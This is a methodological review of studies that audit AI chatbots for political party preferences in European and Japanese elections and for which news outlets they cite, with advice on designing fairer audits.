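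Translation is also the right choice for comparing one model across languages, since the content has to stay the same. For testing how a model treats a country's own politics, it is better to write the items in the local language or take them from local sources. Some political phrases have no safe equivalent. Among Spanish speakers in Catalonia, "the right to decide" usually means a vote on independence, while in Argentina it usually refers to abortion. Auditors should use news articles and speeches in the original language, because a translator may soften or sharpen the tone that the audit is meant to examine.

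An auditor who needs both kinds of test can write half the items in each language and translate each half into the other language, as the Korean and American benchmark Polar does. Comparing original and translated items in the same language helps show whether translation affects the answers.

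## Do chatbots favour particular parties outside the United States?

Chatbots sometimes favour particular parties, but the result depends heavily on what the auditor asks them to do. When researchers had models write about Swedish policy issues, the models did not clearly favour any party. When other researchers asked chatbots to match voters to parties in the Netherlands, Hungary and Japan, the chatbots recommended a few parties far too often and others almost never. In Spain, most AI assistants declined to choose a party.

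| Election | Task | Models or products | Source of party positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2026 | Write texts about policy proposals | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT Chat Latest, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 2512 | Three voting advice applications |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Name the best three parties for a voter's views | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat | Two voting advice applications |
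| Hungary, 2026 | Advise a voter, or give a percentage match with each party | Free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini | Draft of a voting advice application |
| Japan, 2026 | Choose one of 11 parties for a voter with one stated opinion or none | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast (two versions) | A newspaper's party questionnaire and a manifesto comparison, used only as background |
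| Spain, 2026 | Say which party is best on an issue | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Google AI Mode, Google AI Overview | None |

### Writing about the issues

For the Swedish audit in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 policy proposals and the positions of all eight parliamentary parties from voting advice applications. They added ten proposals of their own and combined all 107 with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media captions. Each prompt had neutral, favourable and critical versions, for a total of about 148,000 prompts across the six models.

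Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the stance of each text from +2 (only supportive) to −2 (only critical). The researchers averaged the ratings for the neutral prompts on each proposal and measured how far this average was from each party's answer. The table gives the average distance over 97 proposals, on a scale from 0 (identical positions) to 4. DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral were all within 0.04 of Claude's figures.

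| Party, from left to right | Claude | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to Sweden's Social Democrats, but GPT was almost as close to the Centre Party, and Grok to the Moderates. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a Chalmers University of Technology press release about the study, Bruinsma concludes that the models don't support any party and often end up near the middle of Swedish politics.

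The measure partly produces that middle position. A model that wrote a perfectly balanced text every time would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance to a party would depend only on how strongly the party answered. The distance would be 1 for a party that always chose "agree" or "disagree" and 2 for one that always chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree", even if the two parties took the same side every time. GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its closeness to the Social Democrats may reflect that party's mild answers more than shared views.

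The neutral prompts may not have been entirely neutral either. The researchers' example asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a supportive text, and no model wrote mostly critical texts on any proposal. As with the parliamentary votes, it would help to include dummy models, in this case one that scores 0 on every proposal and one that supports every proposal.

The lack of significant differences is also weak evidence that the models have no preference. Even Claude's gap of 0.31 between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats wasn't statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. The researchers had not finished checking Gemini's ratings against human ones when they published.

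The finding about Grok is firmer, because all the models were tested with the same prompts and measure. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03. Grok's answers were also more supportive of deporting people with dual citizenship, banning burqas in public and sending children to prison.

A model to the right of other models can still be closer to the Swedish centre-left on a given issue. On whether to introduce a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the other models averaged +0.83. The Social Democrats completely disagree with that proposal, so Grok was closer to their position.

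Bruinsma and colleagues cite a similar American study, which found that all the models leaned towards the Democrats. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model's texts put it at 4 on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). It would match the middle party in a parliament with parties at 2, 4 and 7, but would be much closer to the left-wing party in one with parties at 3 and 7.

These default positions matter most when users don't say which side they want argued. On average, the models complied 83–93% of the time when asked to argue for a proposal and 97–99% of the time when asked to argue against one.

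### Matching a voter to a party

Matching voter profiles to parties tests a model's knowledge of the parties more than its own views, and the auditor can check whether each match is right. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority built voter profiles from parties' positions in two voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. It used 200 profiles for each party (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*).

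Chatbots asked for Dutch voting advice put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies*, which reproduces the announcement by the Dutch data protection authority (AP). Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If the test used the same number of voter profiles for each, a perfect adviser would have put those two first in about 13% of cases. The parties' size doesn't explain the result either, since their combined vote share was about 39%, well below 56%.

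Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' later report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), describes a "vacuum cleaner effect" in which chatbots matched most left-wing progressive profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA, most right-wing conservative ones with the PVV, and almost none with parties in the centre. The Christian Democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB hardly ever came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

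This is a different fault from a left-wing or right-wing lean, because a model can disagree with a party and still recommend it to too many voters. In Chen and colleagues' test on Dutch motions, the models' votes agreed least with the PVV and Forum for Democracy. The chatbots in the authority's test still recommended the PVV very often, presumably because it was the best-known party on that side.

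University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots favoured certain Danish parties when asked for voting advice and had a general centrist or left-of-centre bias. The study used a candidate test from the 2022 election, so its results may not reflect the issues and positions in the 2026 campaign.

In Hungary, the advocacy group Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested ChatGPT and Gemini with profiles that copied parties' exact positions. Its preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), focuses on the governing party, Fidesz, and its main challenger, Tisza. The table shows how often each chatbot named the party that matched the profile when asked whom to vote for.

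| Profile | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tisza | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but Gemini's gap is far too large to be due to chance. In half of its answers, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition, a small party unlikely to enter parliament, as the closest match for the Tisza voter. Tisza went on to win two-thirds of the seats, according to Simon in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*.

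Asking ChatGPT for match percentages did not help much. It scored many parties but never Tisza, and it gave the same Fidesz profile a 25–35% match with the Socialist party MSZP in one run and 60–70% in another. A voting advice application would give the same result every time, because it compares the answers one by one.

### Is the problem that the party is new?

Tisza was almost unknown until Péter Magyar became its leading figure in 2024. Training data that ended around then would include a great deal about Fidesz and very little about Tisza. The chatbots' other mistakes suggest that their knowledge was out of date. Every answer either chatbot gave to the Tisza profile discussed parties that weren't standing in the election.

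ChatGPT's problem seems to have been omitting Tisza altogether, since it mentioned the party in only two of its ten answers to that profile. Gemini mentioned Tisza in seven answers but matched it to the profile only once. Evidently, Gemini could name the party but either lacked information about its positions or couldn't distinguish them from those of older opposition parties.

A party's newness can't fully explain such errors. In the Dutch test, the right-wing party JA21, founded in 2020, came up surprisingly often despite getting less media coverage than its rivals, while the CDA, which has existed since 1980, almost never came up. But JA21 was nearly five years old by the time of the test, so the models' training data probably included enough information about its positions.

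An auditor can find out why a model fails to match a profile to the right party by running each profile three times, with no list of parties, with a list of names, and with a short summary of every party's programme. If the names alone correct the match, the model had failed to recall the party. If only the summaries do, it lacked information about the party's positions. If neither does, the model is either poor at matching or tends to avoid recommending that party. The auditor should also record mergers and new names, because a model can be as poor at recognising a renamed party as a new one.

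*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested which parties AI models recommend to voters in Japan. Every prompt listed all 11 parties and told the models to search the web. When the voter gave no policy opinion, the models still recommended Team Mirai, founded in 2025, and the nationalist party Sanseito much less often than their election results would suggest. Vote shares are the only obvious reference point for these prompts, because it is hard to tell from a voter's gender and region which party would suit them.

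### Asking for a recommendation

Miyazaki and Hall collected 36,300 chatbot responses to imaginary voters in the last week of Japan's 2026 campaign. Each voter had a gender, a region and an urban or rural home, and most also had an opinion on one policy. Opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance that a model would recommend the Communist Party by 37–98 percentage points, depending on the model. Supporting an amendment raised the chance that it would recommend the governing Liberal Democrats by 50–68 points. Four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern.

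The Communists were not the only possible match. Two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, hold equally left-wing positions on the constitution. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the result mainly to the Communist Party's website, which is open to AI systems while major newspapers block them. That is plausible, but the test had two other features that could have contributed:

- One opinion leaves several parties tied, so the prompt forced the models to break the tie somehow. A voter with 20 opinions might have got a more varied set of answers.
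- The prompt always listed the parties in the same order, with the Communists ahead of both Reiwa and the Social Democrats. Shuffling the list would have shown whether this mattered.

The chatbots showed no general left-wing bias when the voter gave no opinion. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats in 41–50% of these cases, while GPT-5 Mini refused to choose in 55% and Gemini in 66%. Gemini almost never refused once the voter had stated an opinion, so one sentence in the prompt could change whether an auditor finds it willing to recommend a party. Refusal rates also differed by the voter's politics. GPT-5 Mini refused to choose for 21% of voters with a right-wing opinion and 16% of those with a left-wing one.

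For the Spanish audit, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia and the company Science4Insights wrote 61 questions, such as which party handles immigration best, based on voters' main concerns in official surveys. They asked every assistant each question once each in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that 10.2% of the 1,464 answers recommended a party directly. Grok did so in 40.6% of its answers, ChatGPT in 14.3%, and Claude and Gemini in less than 1%.

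The Socialists received 23.6% of the recommendations, ahead of the left-wing Sumar (16.1%), the conservative PP (15.7%) and the radical-right Vox (10.4%). Whether that favours the Socialists depends on the reference point, because their share was larger than an equal split among the parties would give them but smaller than the roughly one-third of the vote they won in 2023. The PP also won about a third of the vote, and its share of the recommendations fell much further below that. Unlike the Dutch and Hungarian tests, this one had no correct answer to compare with, since nobody can look up which party is "best" on housing.

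The total also depends on which assistants recommend a party at all. Each received 244 questions, so their rates work out to about 99 recommendations from Grok and about 35 from ChatGPT, together 134 of the 149 recommendations. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Can AI decide how I vote?* reports that in the study's first round, in January, ChatGPT recommended a party in 43.2% of its answers and Grok in 35.8%. Grok's share of the two assistants' combined recommendations therefore rose from less than half to about three-quarters.

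Nearly half of ChatGPT's November recommendations seem to have gone to the Socialists, whereas Grok gave the Socialists and the PP about 20% each. Grok's larger role would therefore have moved the overall figures to the right even if neither assistant had changed its preferences. One of the researchers told Catalan News that this effect was significant but couldn't explain the whole shift.

The choice of languages affected the results too. Three-quarters of the questions were in Catalan, Galician or Basque, although most Spaniards speak Spanish at home. In January, the chatbots mentioned the Catalan parties ERC and Junts more often when asked in Catalan, and EH Bildu and the PNV more often when asked in Basque. An auditor who wants a national figure should weight each language by how many voters use it.

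### Describing parties and leaders

An older study, Rozado's *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, found a clearer left-wing lean by measuring how positively models write about politics. Rozado tested 24 models on the 15 most populous European countries and used Wikipedia's labels to classify leaders and parties as left or right. GPT-4o mini scored the tone of the models' answers from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The table gives the averages for the conversational models.

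| Subject | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders in office, 2000–2022 | +0.48 | +0.36 |
| Six largest parties in each country | +0.71 | +0.15 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 |
| "Far left" and "far right" and similar terms | +0.06 | −0.77 |

The gap for parties is more than four times the gap for leaders, probably in large part because of who is on each list. Most leaders of large European countries in those years came from mainstream parties. The six largest parties often include a radical-right one, such as Germany's AfD, and an accurate description of such a party may mention court cases or extremist members. Comparing only the centre-left and centre-right parties would show how much of the gap remains.

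Rozado also asked chatbots for policy recommendations for the EU and the UK, and more than 80% of the recommendations leaned left. The request itself may explain part of this. As a reader commented under the article, people on the left more often want the government to act, so asking for recommendations tends to produce left-wing ones. It would be fairer to also ask which laws, taxes or programmes the government should abolish.

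The models themselves probably contribute as well. The gap between left-wing and right-wing parties was 0.13 in base models and 0.56 in conversational models. However, base models often wrote incoherent answers, which would shrink any gap.

### How much comes from the corpus?

The best evidence about the models comes from comparisons that keep the test material the same. Grok's difference from the other models in Sweden must come from Grok, through either its training or xAI's instructions. ChatGPT's drop from 43% to 14% in Spain is probably due to a change in the product, since the researchers repeated their earlier experiment. However, the election campaign had begun by then.

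Other differences depend on the auditor's choices. Fewer Catalan questions would change the Spanish totals, and a different list of parties would change Rozado's party scores. In the Japanese result, the auditor's influence is harder to separate from the models', because the single opinion created the tie but the models broke it in favour of the Communists.

An auditor could separate these causes by giving one model all three tasks with the same Swedish proposals. The model would write about each proposal, match profiles built from each party's answers, and recommend a party to voters who care about a single issue. If the Social Democrats come out ahead in all three tasks, the model probably favours them. If they come out ahead only in matching, the auditor should first check how accurately the model describes their rivals.

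## Which news sources do AI systems cite outside the United States?

Chatbots with web search mostly cite a few large, established outlets, and they often cite English-language ones even when asked in another language. It is much less clear whether they favour one political side outside the United States, because few audits have used local labels for outlets' political slant. Most people don't yet depend on these citations. The Reuters Institute found in 2026 that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people called AI their main news source.

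### How a citation audit works

A citation audit has four steps:

1. Ask the system a set of questions and save each answer with its links.
2. Reduce each link to its domain, the part of the address that identifies the website.
3. Look up each domain's slant label.
4. Compare the mix of labels with a reference point.

The second step requires judgement because a link listed below an answer may have contributed nothing to the text, and an outlet that appears five times in one answer could count once or five times.

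### 366,000 citations, scored by American voters

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. The models gave these citations in answers to real users who compared AI search systems on a public website between March and May 2025. Only 9% of the citations were to news outlets.

| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
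|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

(The paper's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then the rows wouldn't add up to 100%.)

Left-leaning outlets get at least 19 times as many citations as right-leaning ones, which Yang describes as a pronounced liberal bias. Most citations, however, go to centrist outlets, a broad category here that includes the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail*.

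The slant scores come from a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whom researchers matched to American voter records. An outlet that only Democrats share scores −1, and one that only Republicans share scores +1. The scores therefore reflect an outlet's American audience, even if nearly all its readers live elsewhere. *El País*, *Le Monde*, *The Hindu* and Japan's *Asahi Shimbun* all count as left-leaning. Some of them have roughly that reputation at home, but the category also includes RBC, a Russian business news site, and Sina, a Chinese web portal that must follow government censorship rules. Auditors cannot infer RBC's relationship with the Kremlin from the political party of the Americans who share its articles.

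These labels affect the headline result. *El País*, *Le Monde* and RBC together supply 3.9 of OpenAI's 14.5 percentage points of left-leaning citations, and other foreign outlets probably supply more. Without those three, left-leaning citations would still far outnumber right-leaning ones, so the lean is probably real by American standards. But the study can't show whether the systems favour the left in Spain or India.

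Yang's detailed results also hint at this problem. Among people who asked questions in English, the proportion of news citations that were left-leaning was about ten percentage points higher in Mexico and Russia than in the United States, after adjusting for question type. Their answers may simply have cited more foreign outlets, which American Democrats tend to share.

In their experiment with outlet names, Khan and colleagues sorted European and Chinese outlets only by geography because they knew of no reliable measure of the outlets' political leaning.

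Most of the questions in Yang's data weren't about politics, and the models, which include versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are now old.

### Left of zero, right of Google News

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared three models with Google News rather than a fixed midpoint. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war and Poland's presidential election. They asked in English, set the location to the United States, and used slant labels from Media Bias/Fact Check.

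| System | Average number of outlets per topic | Slant compared with Google News |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 19.8 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.2 | Slightly further left |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.1 | Further right |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11.1 | Further right |

The models cited fewer outlets than Google News, although the difference was not statistically significant for Gemini. The results on slant and Yang's can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Google News showed the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* more prominently than the models did, and the earlier audit of Google's News tab found a slight left lean. GPT-4o Mini could therefore be to the right of Google News and still left of the midpoint.

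The researchers also told the models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing, rich or poor, young or old, and male or female. None of this significantly changed the pattern of sources. By contrast, the models' stated opinions changed a lot when Törnberg and Schimmel changed the asker's politics.

Claude often linked to sites other than news outlets, including official sites such as the White House's and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch. An audit limited to newspapers and broadcasters would miss these citations, even though some come from openly political sources. Gemini featured Anadolu, Turkey's state-run news agency, more prominently than Google News did. State sources are worth counting separately because retrieval from one government's media can change a model's answers.

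### Biased compared with what?

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* criticises earlier audits for not clearly defining neutrality and for rarely separating a system's choices from the popularity of the outlets. In a hypothetical country where left-wing outlets have half the audience and right-wing publishers often block AI crawlers, a chatbot could cite mostly left-wing outlets without favouring them, because it has less access to right-wing ones.

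| Outlets | Citations | Equal shares | Audience shares | Share of articles the chatbot can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50 | 33 | 50 | 60 |
| Centre | 30 | 33 | 30 | 30 |
| Right | 20 | 33 | 20 | 10 |

The chatbot cites left-leaning sources 17 more times than it would if each group had an equal share, and right-leaning sources 13 fewer times. It is neutral relative to audience shares, which its citations match exactly. It favours the right relative to the articles it can open, because right-leaning sources get twice the share of citations that they have of those articles.

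Each column provides a different baseline for the chatbot's citations. Comparing them with equal shares shows whether users see every side equally often. Comparing them with audience shares shows whether the chatbot changes the country's usual mix of news, and comparing them with the share of accessible articles shows whether its own selection adds a slant. An auditor needs the accessible-article share to attribute a bias to the chatbot, but it is the hardest to measure. Audience shares are usually the most practical choice, but the auditor should say whether they cover only websites, because a public broadcaster may have a much larger share of viewers than of online readers.

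*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* audited four search engines and two chatbots, Copilot and ChatGPT, before the 2024 European Parliament election, using neutral questions in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. It compared how often the results mentioned each political family with past votes, polls and media coverage. The search engines mentioned the radical right more often than any of these measures would predict, so the finding doesn't depend on which one is used. The evidence on chatbots is weaker, partly because it comes from only 128 answers. The study also counted mentions of parties, not cited outlets, and an article that mentions a party may be attacking it.

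*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), an Icelandic audit, used a national survey of the politics of each outlet's audience to score an AI system's citations. Of the 153 citations to outlets in the survey, 57% went to those with right-leaning audiences. This is the opposite of the lean Yang reports, although the sample is small and covers only nine outlets. The audit's reference point was the politics of the population, so if Iceland's most-read news sites happen to have right-leaning audiences, a system that cited outlets in proportion to their readership would show the same lean.

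### Local questions, English sources

Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. Copilot relied disproportionately on British and American media, such as the BBC and *The Economist*, even when the questions weren't in English.

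Copilot's Swedish answers relied heavily on English-language sources, even though the researchers used a Swedish internet address. It cited none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, although they had covered the election. Instead, it often cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations. The researchers attribute the outlets' absence to Swedish publishers blocking AI crawlers.

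Asking about a Taiwanese election is a hard test of whether a system uses Swedish sources, since foreign outlets had probably published much more about it than Swedish ones had. Questions about Swedish pensions might have produced a different mix of sources. But the topic alone does not easily explain the absence of every major commercial outlet.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) also found heavy use of English-language sources when it tested six chatbots on news from six regions, most of them not English-speaking. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source overall, and nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations, while RBC, the most-cited Russian outlet, received 2.2%. Russian sources may still have received more citations than English ones in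 total, because the remaining 92% could include many smaller Russian sites. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) similarly reports that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines.

Relying on English-language sources can have political effects even when a chatbot favors neither left nor right. Foreign correspondents write about a country's elections, scandals and relations with the correspondents' home governments, but rarely about a dispute over regional hospitals. A chatbot could cite a balanced set of international newspapers and still leave out a regional party's arguments. Auditors should therefore record each source's country and language as well as its slant.

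### The missing BBC

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, tested four AI tools in October and November 2025 for *AI's got news for you* (2026). The tools answered 100 news questions, generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, on subjects from politics to sport. The table combines figures from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), the accompanying press release, and Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026).

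| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Answers that cite it | Share of all news links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | *Guardian* | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | *Guardian* | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in more of its answers than Gemini did, but the paper made up a larger share of Gemini's news links. An auditor should report both measures because they rank the tools differently.

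ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, the UK's most popular news source. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of answers but rarely cited right-leaning outlets. The *Telegraph* appeared in 4% of answers, GB News in 3%, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. This gave users a left-leaning selection of newspapers, though the reason may have little to do with politics.

Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, used IPPR's figures to measure how far a few outlets dominate. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of each outlet's percentage share. A total above 2,000 counts as highly concentrated, and the BBC's 41% share on Google AI Overviews contributes 1,681 by itself. All four AI tools were more concentrated than any of the ways British people reached online news in 2017, including search, social media and direct visits.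 Nielsen notes that the two aren't directly comparable, because the older data mostly tracked real users while IPPR wrote prompts. However, the gap is large enough that the difference in method is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Deals and blocks

Publishers can ask AI companies not to crawl their websites by listing the blocked crawlers in a file called robots.txt, as the BBC does. OpenAI says it respects the BBC's choice, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. But Perplexity often cited the BBC despite the block. Perplexity told Tobitt's publication, *Press Gazette*, that it respects such files but also works with outside crawlers, and that it has changed its agreements with them. Google lets publishers opt out of Gemini separately, but at the time of the test they couldn't leave AI Overviews without becoming less visible in Google's ordinary search. Because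 of these differences, the BBC's share of news links ranged from zero to 41%, even though its politics were the same in every case.

Licensing deals may have the opposite effect. The *Guardian* has one with OpenAI, which could help explain its prominence in ChatGPT. It can't be the whole explanation, because the paper had an even larger share of Gemini's links. Nor does a deal guarantee citations. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp covers the *Sun*, which appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers.

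Minici and colleagues have stronger evidence that deals with outlets affect how AI systems treat them. They listed 68 outlets with public OpenAI partnerships and found that GPT-4o Mini ranked them higher and gave them more space than the other systems did. Comparing systems is better than a simple count because a good or popular outlet should do well in all of them. Part of the gap in space could still be due to GPT-4o Mini returning more news sites overall, while Claude returned more government sites. Comparing the same outlets before and after they sign would be more convincing.

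Recording which outlets the chatbot could open on the day of the test can help an auditor separate the effect of crawler blocks from any political preference in the chatbot's citations. Suppose a country has ten left-wing and ten right-wing outlets of similar size, and nine of the left-wing outlets but only three of the right-wing ones allow AI crawlers. A chatbot that cites each open outlet ten times will give the left 90 citations and the right 30. Users will see three times as many left-wing citations, even though the chatbot treats every outlet it can open equally. If it cited each open left-wing outlet ten times and each open right-wing outlet only five times, the blocks could not explain that difference per outlet.

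Paywalls seem to matter less than crawler blocks. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), at McGill University, found that AI models covered 64% of paywalled Canadian stories and 70% of free ones, mostly because they could find free versions of the paywalled ones elsewhere. The models linked to Canadian news sites in 52% of their answers but often didn't name any Canadian source in the text. ChatGPT named one in 54% of answers and Gemini in only 2%. Users who don't look at the links may therefore not know whose reporting they are reading.

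Losing an outlet doesn't necessarily make answers less accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, three of the six models cited the BBC in under 1% of their responses and still answered more than 84% of questions correctly. Many outlets report facts such as an election result, but an investigation or a particular political argument may appear in only one.

IPPR also warns that a tool's sources can change suddenly. A new deal with a publisher, a publisher's decision to block the tool, or a new search provider could make an audit out of date even if the model stays the same, so the auditor should repeat the test on several dates.

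### Does the cited outlet support the answer?

Counting citations assumes that the system used the sources it lists. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested this assumption in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked 2,709 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

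The study can't show which outlets the assistants would normally choose. Each prompt asked them to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally blocked AI crawlers allowed them for the test. Even so, Georgia's public broadcaster reported that most answers defaulted to English-language material.

The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including claims that the cited page didn't support and answers with no direct links. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. One of the other six was about a mumps outbreak, though the question was about the Gulf of Mexico. A citation audit that used the whole list would count all six unused articles. Gemini attributed claims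 to Canada's CBC but linked to five other websites, so an audit of its links would miss CBC.

Some errors could directly affect a political audit. When asked whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator, Gemini described Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, as one of his critics, although SVT had only reported other people's criticism. A citation count would miss this error because it would record SVT as a neutral source, even though the answer presented it to the user as taking sides.

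A chatbot might cite left-wing and right-wing newspapers equally often but represent 90% of the left-wing articles accurately and only 60% of the right-wing ones. Citation counts would not reveal this difference, but an auditor can check for it by having local readers compare a sample of answers with the cited articles and reporting the results separately for each political side.
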